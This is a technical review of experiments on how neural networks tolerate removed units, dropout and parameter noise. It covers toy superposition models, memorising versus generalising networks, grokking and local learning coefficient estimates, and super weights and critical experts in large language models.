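The usual toy model compresses a list of features into a few hidden units and reconstructs the list from them. Without dropout, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the reconstruction, so training doesn't favor aligning features with individual units. When features are rarely active, a model with two hidden units can represent five of them as the corners of a regular pentagon. With dropout at p = 0.4, it represents at most four, in opposite pairs along the two units' axes. Reconstruction is worse than without dropout,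 and it remains worse with further training. At p = 0.15, both the amount of superposition and the loss of performance fall between those of the other two cases.

The usual explanation is that a feature spread over k units keeps all of them with probability only (1 − p)ᵏ, which at p = 0.4 is 60 percent for one unit and about 8 percent for five. But spreading also makes each removal less harmful, which is why R₁ favours copies. In a linear version of the toy model with two perpendicular features and two units, these effects cancel exactly. Turning the features away from the axes reduces the error in the active feature but leaks some of its signal into the other feature, so the total expected squared error stays the same.

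This balance may explain why dropout's effect depends on its rate and on how common and important the features are. In a similar model with equally important, rarely active features, low dropout rates turned the features away from the axes, and the features aligned with the axes only at rates above roughly 50 percent. When features are common and differ in importance, dropout can increase superposition slightly.

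These toy models have fewer units than features, which leaves little room for copies, whereas Zhang and Xu's networks had far more units than their simple tasks needed. Larger networks may have less superposition within each layer and more redundancy between layers, but the toy models cannot test this. Removing 10 percent of the units may delete whole features from one network and small parts of many features from another.

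### Lesions and the dimension of representations

In *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness* (2024), Prince, Fajardo and colleagues trained ten copies of the image classifier AlexNet that differed only in their dropout rate, from 0 to 90 percent in steps of 10. They applied dropout to two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. The networks' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of one another, and the network trained with 50 percent dropout was the most accurate.

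They then set random groups of up to 95 percent of the units in fc6 to zero, repeated each removal with ten different groups, and recorded accuracy as a share of the intact network's. The network trained without dropout lost accuracy steadily as they removed more units. Tolerance increased with the training dropout rate up to about 70 percent, though the most tolerant network was not the most accurate. Networks trained with higher dropout rates became brittle under large removals.

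The peak near 70 percent may be specific to that layer. In fc7, which is closer to the output, tolerance kept rising with the dropout rate. Prince and colleagues also trained only one network per rate, and their error bars measure variation across choices of removed units, not across training runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

They also found that higher dropout lowered the dimension of the representations in fc6. They measured this by recording the layer's activity on 1,000 images, splitting its variance into independent components, and fitting a power law to the largest 250. With more dropout, the variance fell faster from one component to the next, so fewer components accounted for most of it. More units were also active for each image, as one would expect if the computation were spread across more of them.

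A representation can lose dimensions while the low-loss region gains them, because the first dimension counts independent patterns of activity across inputs and the second counts independent ways to change the parameters. Suppose m units feed a single output directly, the loss is squared error, and the units' activity has only r independent patterns on the data. Then there are m − r independent changes to the outgoing weights that leave the output on the data unchanged. Twenty units with identical activity allow nineteen such changes, while twenty with independent activity allow none. This calculation doesn't establish that dropout enlarged the region for AlexNet's fc6, because fc6 feeds another layer rather than the output, and Prince and colleagues did not measure the region.

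*Excitation Dropout* (2018) describes a variant of dropout that also spread contributions over a larger number of less specialised units. Networks trained with it were more robust to losing up to 500 of the units most relevant to the answer, which is a harsher test than removing units at random.

### Language models trained without dropout

Many recent language models avoid the problem because their developers don't use dropout in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this practice on BERT, which fills in missing words, and on Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. Each model saw its training data only once, so it had little chance to overfit.

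Models trained without dropout had lower loss on new text. Without dropout, the Pythia models also judged grammar better. BERT answered questions better and was marginally better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was still worse than using none. In the larger Pythia model, 15 percent dropout did less harm than 30 percent.

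Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT. MEND, an editing method that computes changes to the weights, worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an editor would need to change all of them. This fits the idea that dropout creates redundancy, but they did not count copies or remove units, and a second method, ReFT, which alters internal activations, worked equally well on both kinds of model.

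Removal tests are more informative for models pretrained without dropout, because pretraining did not directly reward the tolerance that the tests measure. Width can still produce some tolerance, as Shevchenko and Mondelli found in networks trained without dropout. But a poor score is harder to interpret, since a model that has never run with missing units may fail because the resulting activations are unfamiliar.

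Differences in dropout confound comparisons between older and newer models. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 10 percent dropout, whereas the developers of LLaMA reported none. GPT-2-small, the model in Li and Janson's ablation experiments, therefore belongs to a family trained with units randomly dropped. If it tolerates ablation better than a newer model of similar size, the difference may come from its training rather than from a larger solution region in parameter space.

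An experimenter also needs to know how a model was trained after pretraining. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT models, including those pretrained without it, at a rate of 10 percent for question answering and 15 percent for sentence comparison.

The advice applies to models trained for a single pass over their data. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest models typically train this way, but that dropout is known to help when the data repeat. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed a schedule for scarce data that uses no dropout in the first pass and raises the rate in later ones. Under such a schedule, models that made more passes would also have trained more with units missing, so comparing models with different numbers of passes would mix the effect of repeated data with the effect of dropout.

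## Tests on networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Two networks can fit their training data perfectly even though one has memorised the answers and the other has learned a rule. Memorised answers take more information to describe than a rule, so a memorising network should need more precise weights and sit in a smaller low-loss region. If tolerance to losing units reflects the size of that region, memorising networks should lose accuracy sooner as units are removed. They usually do, but the experiments showing this did not measure the region's size in the same networks.

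### Random labels

Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images. Shuffling leaves the number of images in each class unchanged but breaks the link between an image and its label, so a network can fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them.

| Network | Training images | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Any hidden unit |
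| 11-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | Feature maps in the last three layers |
| 50-layer residual network | ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | Feature maps in the last three layers |

They set units to zero in random order, repeated each test with ten different orders, and recorded accuracy on the training images, where all the networks start close to 100 percent. Test accuracy would have been useless because a network that has learned random labels has nothing to generalise.

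For all three kinds of network, accuracy fell faster when some or all of the labels were random, but a larger share of random labels did not always make it fall faster still.

Removing units tests only the directions that correspond to single units. Morcos and colleagues therefore also added random noise to all the units at once, in proportion to each unit's normal variation. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained on random labels again lost accuracy sooner as the noise increased, so their fragility is not limited to the directions of single units.

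Their explanation is that a memorising network has more to store and so uses more of its units, which makes random removal more likely to disable one it depends on. Suppose a network depends on all u of its working units and the rest are idle. If an experimenter removes a fraction f of the units at random, the chance that every working unit survives is about (1 − f)ᵘ. At f = 0.2, this is 51 percent for a network with three working units and 0.1 percent for one with thirty.

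The network with three working units is far more tolerant, although it has no redundancy. Its tolerance comes from its idle units, which also create flat directions in parameter space, so in this case tolerance and an extended region occur together. Morcos and colleagues add that the argument holds only if the memorising network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity.

### The same labels, different test accuracy

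Random labels change the task, so the task rather than the type of solution may make these networks fragile. To check, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, varying the starting weights, training data order and learning rate.

Of the 200 networks, the five that did best on new images tolerated removal better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, networks with more test error tended to have a smaller area under the ablation curve. The networks seemed to fall into groups with different levels of tolerance rather than varying gradually, although the same relation also appeared within groups.

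Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate of these 200 networks to get a wide range of test accuracies. But Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave ResNet18 both higher test accuracy and lower estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC). The learning rate could therefore have changed the region, the tolerance and the test accuracy of the 200 networks. That would fit the hypothesis, but the learning rate could also have affected tolerance in some way unrelated to the region.

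The same applies to their test of ablation as a way to choose training settings. They trained two networks at each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations and picked the one with the largest area. That combination had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13 percent of draws, and was among the top five in 83 percent and the top ten in 98 percent. The corresponding figures for a random pick are 2, 10 and 21 percent. Choosing by area is therefore better for avoiding bad settings than for finding the best one, though the average loss in test accuracy was only about 1 percentage point.

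The area also signalled the start of overfitting in a network trained on MNIST. It began to fall when the loss on new images diverged from the loss on the training images.

Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity over a batch of examples, also made CIFAR-10 networks substantially more tolerant of ablation. Differences in tolerance between networks with and without it therefore partly reflect the networks' design.

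### Copies in memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether training with dropout would make a memorising network tolerant of ablation. They trained networks with 2,048 units per hidden layer on MNIST, using either correct or completely random labels and dropout rates of 10, 20 or 30 percent.

Networks trained on random labels and networks trained on correct labels both lost little training accuracy when the share of removed units was below the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on correct labels tolerated the removal of units about equally well whatever their dropout rate.

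Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network becomes less sensitive to losing units by storing copies of its information in other units, but only as many copies as training requires. Suppose that classifying an image depends on ten stored items and the network has three copies of each. If 20 percent of the units are removed, the chance of losing all three copies of an item is 0.8 percent, and all ten items remain for about 92 percent of images. If half the units are removed, the chance rises to 12.5 percent per item, and all ten remain for only 26 percent of images.

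A removal test at a rate below the one used in training can therefore fail to distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one.

### Damage to particular classes

As AlexNet's bed unit showed, overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes. The point arose in a dispute about selective units, meaning units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues scored selectivity as

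(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is a unit's average activity on the class that excites it most and μ₂ its average activity on all the others. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss after its removal was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, the latter mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

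Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately and reached a different conclusion. In one layer of AlexNet, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percent, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 percent. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percent. With 365 classes of equal size, misclassifying every image in one class could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

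They then removed several units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal would most hurt performance on a given class. Averaged over classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 percent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. This network would therefore pass a test that removes ten random units, even though removing ten well-chosen units greatly reduces its accuracy on a particular class.

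The two findings are compatible, since Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its overall importance. However, anyone claiming that a network tolerates a removal needs to specify which inputs the claim covers.

### Pairs of units and retraining

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) first examines a network small enough to test every unit and every pair of units in its first hidden layer. The network has 20 units in that layer and 10 in the second, and it classifies 94.6 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while four others had so little effect that Meyes and colleagues considered them candidates for pruning. The incoming weights of those four had barely changed from their random starting values.

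Removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly with either unit removed, but misclassified those same sixes with both removed. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with each unit able to compensate for the loss of the other.

When two units are redundant, cross-terms in the loss make removing both do more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Accuracy can show the same pattern without redundancy, because a network's answer changes only when the correct class loses its lead. If the lead is 3 and two unrelated units each contribute 2 to it, removing one reduces the lead to 1 and leaves the answer right, but removing both reduces it to -1 and makes the answer wrong.

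Meyes and colleagues also removed a quarter of the filters in either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, and retrained it. After one pass through ImageNet, the network was within 1 percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among its five highest-ranked classes. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80 percent of the filters in the layer were gone, and the network recovered to within 4 points.

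This shows that VGG-19 can perform well without most of those filters, but it is weak evidence about the region around the original solution, because one pass through ImageNet uses about 1.2 million images, enough to move the remaining weights a long way. Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustments are a better test of whether there are weights nearby that work.

### The area under the ablation curve

The area under the ablation curve seemed to predict generalisation, and El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) used it in *AL2* as a single number for comparing networks. AL2 is a training penalty on the activity of the last layer of features that grows stronger over time to discourage late memorisation. They trained networks on MNIST with 75 percent of the labels wrong, then set between 0 and 100 percent of the activations in that layer to zero.

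The last column of the table below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of a network's above-chance accuracy that remains, averaged over all removal rates. The calculation assumes that each curve starts near the network's test accuracy and ends at 10 percent, which is chance for ten digits. A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line would score 0.5.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Test accuracy | Area under the curve | Share retained |
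|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 100 | 84.2% | 35.4% | 0.34 |
| No extra penalty | 700 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 0.33 |
| AL2 | 100 | 95.3% | 77.8% | 0.80 |
| AL2 | 700 | 68.5% | 47.7% | 0.64 |
| Dropout | 100 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.83 |
| Dropout | 700 | 55.4% | 41.4% | 0.69 |

El Helou and colleagues describe the curve as accuracy on the training set, but the numbers only make sense if they scored it against the correct labels. When 75 percent of the training labels are wrong, a network that recognises every digit matches only 25 percent of them. The AL2 network had a training loss of 2.22 after 100 passes. A network that recognises every digit and has memorised no wrong labels can reach about 2.21 at best, so the AL2 network had learned the digits and almost nothing else. It could not have reached an area of 77.8 percent if scored against the training labels.

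With correct labels, the curve starts at roughly the test accuracy, so a network that generalises worse gets a smaller area even if it tolerates removal equally well. This explains most of the fall in area for the network without a penalty, which lost more than half its area as it memorised, while the share of accuracy it retained hardly changed. The other two networks lost some tolerance, though less than their areas suggest.

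Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem in their random-label tests, where every curve starts near 100 percent. If curves start at different heights, an experimenter needs to report the starting accuracy alongside the area.

### Two solutions in one training run

A closer comparison would use one network, trained on one dataset, that first memorises and later generalises. This happens in grokking, where the network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data early but continues to fail on new data for a long time before improving sharply. Researchers usually study grokking on modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers below a prime p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 possible pairs, and training uses only some of them.

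*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation, and it is efficient if it needs only small weights to produce large logits (the scores the network converts into probabilities). The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, so once it exists, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

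Memorising becomes less efficient with each additional training example, whereas the efficiency of a rule that works on all inputs doesn't depend on the amount of data. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. Experiments confirmed two predictions that follow from this. A network that has grokked returns to poor test accuracy if training continues on a much smaller dataset ("ungrokking"). Near the critical size, test accuracy can rise late but only to a middling level ("semi-grokking").

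Efficiency, meaning the same output from smaller weights, does not always determine how many units share a computation. Twenty copies of a ReLU unit with weights a/√20 and b/√20 can replace a single unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. The total output is unchanged, because 20·(a/√20)·(b/√20) = ab, and so is the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay therefore favours neither version, but removing one unit eliminates the whole output in the single-unit version and only a twentieth of it in the other. If the units square their input instead, twenty copies require about 2.7 times as much squared weight to produce the same output, so weight decay favours the single unit.

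### Removal during grokking

In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) applied test-time dropout at different stages of grokking. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 53 from half the possible pairs. At each stage, they held the weights fixed and plotted test accuracy against dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They call this plot a dropout robustness curve.

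- Until about pass 500, accuracy on new pairs was near zero at every dropout rate.
- At pass 1,000, accuracy had begun to rise, but even a little dropout reduced it.
- From about pass 1,500, dropout below 0.2 made almost no difference, and accuracy did not fall substantially until the rate reached 0.5.

Salah and Yevick conclude that generalising makes a network less sensitive to changes in its structure. The second and third curves support this, but the first doesn't show how well the memorising solution tolerates the removal of units. The solution's test accuracy is already near zero with every unit in place, so removing units could barely lower it. A test of its tolerance would have to use the training pairs, because the solution works only on those.

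A second measurement has the same weakness. Salah and Yevick ran each network 100 times with random dropout at a rate of 0.3 and recorded how much its test accuracy varied between runs. The variance was negligible during memorisation, rose quickly when generalisation began, and fell to almost zero again once test accuracy was high. They propose the rise as an early warning of grokking. But the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 with average m is at most m(1−m), which is about 0.01 at m = 0.01 and 0.25 at m = 0.5. Some rise and fall would therefore occur as test accuracy moved from near 0 to near 1, even if the network's tolerance of dropout did not change.

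Idle units could also explain part of the tolerance after grokking. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 units to sort small grids of magnetic spins into four energy bands. The network first memorised 4,000 grids and reached about 83 percent test accuracy much later. During that transition, from roughly 10,000 to 17,000 training passes, many units became inactive and many weights shrank towards zero, especially in the later layers. Most random removals should do less harm to such a network because fewer of its units are working.

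Hutchison and Yevick used dropout only in training, so they did not test how trained networks respond to it. Dropping as few as 4 percent of units during training made the network generalise earlier and suppressed grokking, while the number of important units stayed roughly constant. A comparison of the memorising and generalising solutions in one run should therefore use a network trained without dropout.

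### The local learning coefficient during grokking

A lower LLC means a more extended region, so the hypothesis predicts a lower LLC for the generalising solution. Estimates from 2023 for modular addition are consistent with this prediction. In networks that had learned the rule, the LLC grew in proportion to p, at about 8p. In networks of the same design that memorised a random operation, it grew roughly with p² and closely followed the number of training examples for p up to 25. At p = 23, the trends give an LLC of about 180 for the networks that learned the rule and 420 for those that memorised. However, the memorising networks had no rule to find, so this compares solutions to two different tasks.

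The networks that learned addition modulo 53 contained between four and seven separate circuits for it, yet their LLC estimates were within about 10 percent of one another. If extra circuits can partly replace one that an experimenter removes, tolerance of ablation could vary among these networks while the LLC stays nearly the same.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC during grokking. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, and averaged the results over 100 runs at p = 53. The LLC rose to a peak while the network was still failing on new pairs, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Training accuracy barely changed in that period. The LLC estimates used only training data, so unlike Salah and Yevick's curves, they do not follow test accuracy by construction.

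Estimates made before the end of training need caution, because the theory behind them assumes that the network is at a minimum, and a network still moving toward another solution is not. In the 2023 experiments, these estimates were much more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates for fully trained networks.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all the curvatures. It rose and fell with the LLC until the end of grokking. The LLC then kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. They interpret this as fewer constrained directions, with the loss rising more steeply along those that remain. An experimenter who compared ablation with late changes in flatness would therefore reach opposite conclusions using the LLC and using the trace.

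The evidence for the fall in the LLC comes from the measurements, because Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not by themselves predict it. For a network with K hidden units, the coefficient is at most ½pK for the memorising solution and ½K(3p − 1) for a typical generalising solution, which is almost three times as much. The two are hard to compare because the memorising formula treats the incoming weights as frozen, while the generalising formula counts all 3p weights of each unit except for one flat direction, the rescaling of incoming against outgoing weights. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct units, which lowers its coefficient in proportion.

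Width also complicates the test. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, networks of every width generalised, but the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. They conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant units added. In the 2023 experiments, larger networks had only slightly higher LLC estimates. Shevchenko and Mondelli found that wider networks tolerate the removal of units better. If Cullen and colleagues' result extends to other networks, tolerance and the LLC could therefore rise together as width increases, whereas the hypothesis predicts that tolerance falls as the LLC rises.

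Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53. The study estimated the LLC of the 168 that grokked, before and after grokking, to predict how long grokking takes from the change in nL + λ log n, the score that determines which region a Bayesian learner prefers. The relation was in the expected direction but explained little of the variation between runs. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok, which might have shown whether solutions that persist have a different LLC.

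Estimation error may cause part of the scatter. Lakkapragada also tested the estimator on two-layer linear networks of different rank, where the coefficient follows a known quadratic formula. The fitted curve had the right shape, but its two main terms were about 13 and 14 percent too small.

The LLC can also change when no new solution forms. In a 2026 experiment, 20 runs of the toy model of superposition differed only in their random seed. About a quarter showed a clean jump in which the weights began to make full use of a second dimension, and in those runs the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments. But the LLC drifted about three times as much in a setting with more active features, where the model keeps only two features and no such jump occurs. A change in the LLC is therefore not enough on its own to show a switch between solutions.

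None of these grokking experiments measured both tolerance to removal and the LLC on the same checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). Salah and Yevick, Cullen and colleagues, and Lakkapragada all used addition modulo 53, but with different networks and training settings, so comparing their curves would not show whether tolerance and the LLC change at the same point in training.

### Random and targeted removal

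Pope (2022) proposes in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits, which work on many inputs, and that this bias explains grokking. Hebbar (2022) asked for neglected research on neural networks in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, and Pope recommended *Hypothesis* but added that he was not certain the hypothesis was correct.

If general circuits replace many narrow ones, computation that was spread over many units may end up in a few. Deleting the most important units should then do more damage late in training than early on, which looks like the opposite of Morcos and colleagues' finding.

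Both results can hold in the same network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. Early in training, 100 units each supply 1 percent of the output, and late in training, five units each supply 20 percent.

| Removal of five units | Early network | Late network |
|---|---|---|
| Random: average share of output lost | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Random: chance of hitting no working unit | 59% | 97.5% |
| Targeted at the most important: share of output lost | 5% | 100% |

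Random removal takes away the same share of the output on average, because each unit is equally likely to be removed. But it usually has little effect on the late network, which should therefore stay accurate in more of these tests, although targeted removal destroys its accuracy.

The late network also has 995 idle units instead of 900, which gives it more flat directions if idle units output zero. A large region would then be associated with greater tolerance of random removal but, contrary to the hypothesis, less tolerance of targeted removal. Redundant copies also supply flat directions, but they protect against both kinds of removal.

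Hutchison and Yevick observed sparse networks after grokking, which fits the idea that computation is concentrated in a few units, but they did not test this by deleting those units. Zhou and colleagues used targeted removal, but only on networks that generalise. Comparing memorising and generalising networks under targeted removal would test the idea directly.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, thinks Pope's account loosely agrees with his own on why generalising circuits prevail over memorising ones, but that it would not easily explain semi-grokking. The accounts also differ over Pope's assumption that there are intermediate circuits between pure memorising and pure generalising. Shah concedes that Pope was right about the transition being smooth. He had earlier imagined a random walk that eventually reaches the generalising circuit.

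If a network forms intermediate circuits by merging narrow circuits into broader ones step by step, the damage from targeted removal should increase gradually over training. If one complete circuit replaces another instead, most of the increase should come while the memorising circuit is losing strength.

### Generalisation as a substitute for region size

Networks that generalise tolerate random removal better than networks that memorise, and in grokking they also have a lower LLC. These findings are only limited evidence that tolerance indicates a low LLC, because generalising solutions do not always have larger regions than memorising ones.

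Lakkapragada compared two models on a regression task built from sine waves. A wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a linear model whose inputs were already sine and cosine waves generalised. The memorising network had the lower LLC. Lakkapragada attributes this to the many degenerate directions in the wide network, but mentions the result only in a footnote, without figures.

The two models have different architectures, so the result does not contradict the fall in the LLC within a single grokking network. But it does mean that a solution can generalise well and still occupy a small region. An ordinary linear model with independent inputs has no flat directions, however well it predicts new data, and removing any input it uses changes its predictions.

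The correlation Morcos and colleagues found between tolerance and test accuracy therefore cannot replace a measurement of the region. Their 200 CIFAR-10 networks would suit that measurement because they share an architecture and a dataset. An experimenter could also check whether tolerance still predicts the LLC among networks with similar test accuracy.

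## Tests on large language models

Researchers have tested large language models in two largely separate ways. Some add random noise to the parameters to see how far the low-loss region extends. Others remove layers, attention heads, experts or single weights. A model that tolerates noise across billions of parameters may still fail when a single one is removed.

### Random noise and the stable region

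Chen and colleagues draw a random number for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, multiply these numbers by a noise scale α, and add them to the parameters. In a model with D parameters, this moves the parameters a distance of about α√D. They then score the model on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. Their main tests use chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

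For Qwen2.5-7B, the general-knowledge score stayed at 0.76 and the mathematics score at 0.84 up to a noise scale of 0.0015. The safety score stayed at 1 up to 0.001. The programming score began to fall earlier than it collapsed:

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

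The score drops by 0.14 up to 0.004 and by the remaining 0.74 between 0.004 and 0.006. The edge of the region is steep, but the model loses some ability before reaching it.

Each curve follows only one random direction, because different directions gave almost identical results. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues conclude with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001 and the programming score was zero by 0.006, so widths from the two experiments should not be combined.

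The stable region grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had no clear stable region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Like other measurements along random directions, these widths do not measure how many directions are flat.

Part of the steepness comes from marking answers as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead scored Qwen2.5-7B on the probabilities it assigned, performance changed smoothly. The loss of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained also changed smoothly. It rose by 0.02 at a noise scale of 0.005 and by 0.08 at 0.01, the fourfold increase that curvature alone would give when the noise scale doubles. At 0.02, curvature alone would give a rise of 0.32, but the actual rise was 0.63. The second-order formula therefore fails well before the loss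 becomes very large, though the loss does not jump suddenly.

### Steep directions and fine-tuning

Random directions harm a model much less than the worst ones do. When Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the most harmful direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

They also derive a guarantee that covers all directions. If noise of scale σ leaves an average score of p, then after any move of length ℓ the average score under the same noise is at least

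Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ℓ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the formula guarantees a score of 0.61 after a move of length 0.003, but only 0.02 after a move of length 0.01. Random noise at that scale moves a 7-billion-parameter model by about 251, or 25,000 times as far. The guarantee is therefore useless for most removals, which move the parameters much farther than 0.01.

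Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a broad region for basic abilities and that later fine-tuning creates narrower regions near it for safety, mathematics and programming. In Llama and Qwen, the safety region was as wide as the basic one, and the programming region was narrower. In Mistral, the safety region was much narrower than the basic one. All the large models tested were chat models, so the tests did not compare one model before and after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues inferred the order in which the regions form from their widths.

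Moving Qwen2.5-7B's parameters in the direction given by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data made the model's safety score collapse quickly but left its other scores intact. The same parameters can therefore be inside one task's low-loss region and outside another's.

Their GPT-2 experiments also connect dropout to the width of the region. Continuous dropout multiplies the units' outputs by the random factors used in Gaussian dropout. The table compares it with ordinary training and with training that adds noise directly to the weights. The last column shows the loss on the original text after fine-tuning on other web text, which moved the weights by about 3.9. Noise with a scale of 0.035 moves them by about 394.

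| Training method | Loss without noise | Loss at noise scale 0.02 | Loss at noise scale 0.035 | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| Continuous dropout, weak (0.1) | 3.06 | 3.25 | 4.97 | 10.42 |
| Continuous dropout, strong (0.4) | 3.23 | 3.30 | 3.72 | 7.60 |
| Noise on the weights | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 6.69 |

Strong dropout cut the rise in loss at the largest noise scale from 4.36 to 0.49, almost as much as training with weight noise did. This supports a link between tolerating noisy units and finding a solution in a wide region of parameter space, although Chen and colleagues did not remove any units from the trained models.

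They also claim that tolerance to random noise corresponds strictly to resistance to forgetting during fine-tuning. But the model trained with weak dropout, which tolerated random noise better than the ordinary model, had a higher loss at the largest fine-tuning distance on all four fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuning also damaged the ordinary model more than noise that moved its parameters a hundred times farther. Tolerance in typical directions is therefore a poor guide to tolerance in chosen directions, which include the directions used in ablation.

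### Single weights that break a model

Yu and colleagues found that setting a handful of weights, which they call super weights, to zero could ruin a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

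| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal. But the weights in these five models were chosen by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had found the weights whose removal causes damage by looking for extreme spikes in the model's internal activity. The five models could still contain critical weights that a search by size misses.

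The harmless deletions show that how far the parameters move does not determine how much performance drops. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so deleting them moves the parameters farther. Subramanian and colleagues report that earlier researchers also removed the smallest 30 to 50 percent of a language model's weights without retraining before performance collapsed.

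### Experts that break a model

Some language models divide parts of each layer into small subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, by Su, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that a few of these experts are as critical as super weights.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score, intact | Critical experts removed | Random experts removed |
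|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The tasks differ between models, so the drops in score are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on reasoning, and its score on competition mathematics fell to zero, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Qwen3 kept most of its average score, although its perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. A removal test based only on perplexity would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on task scores.

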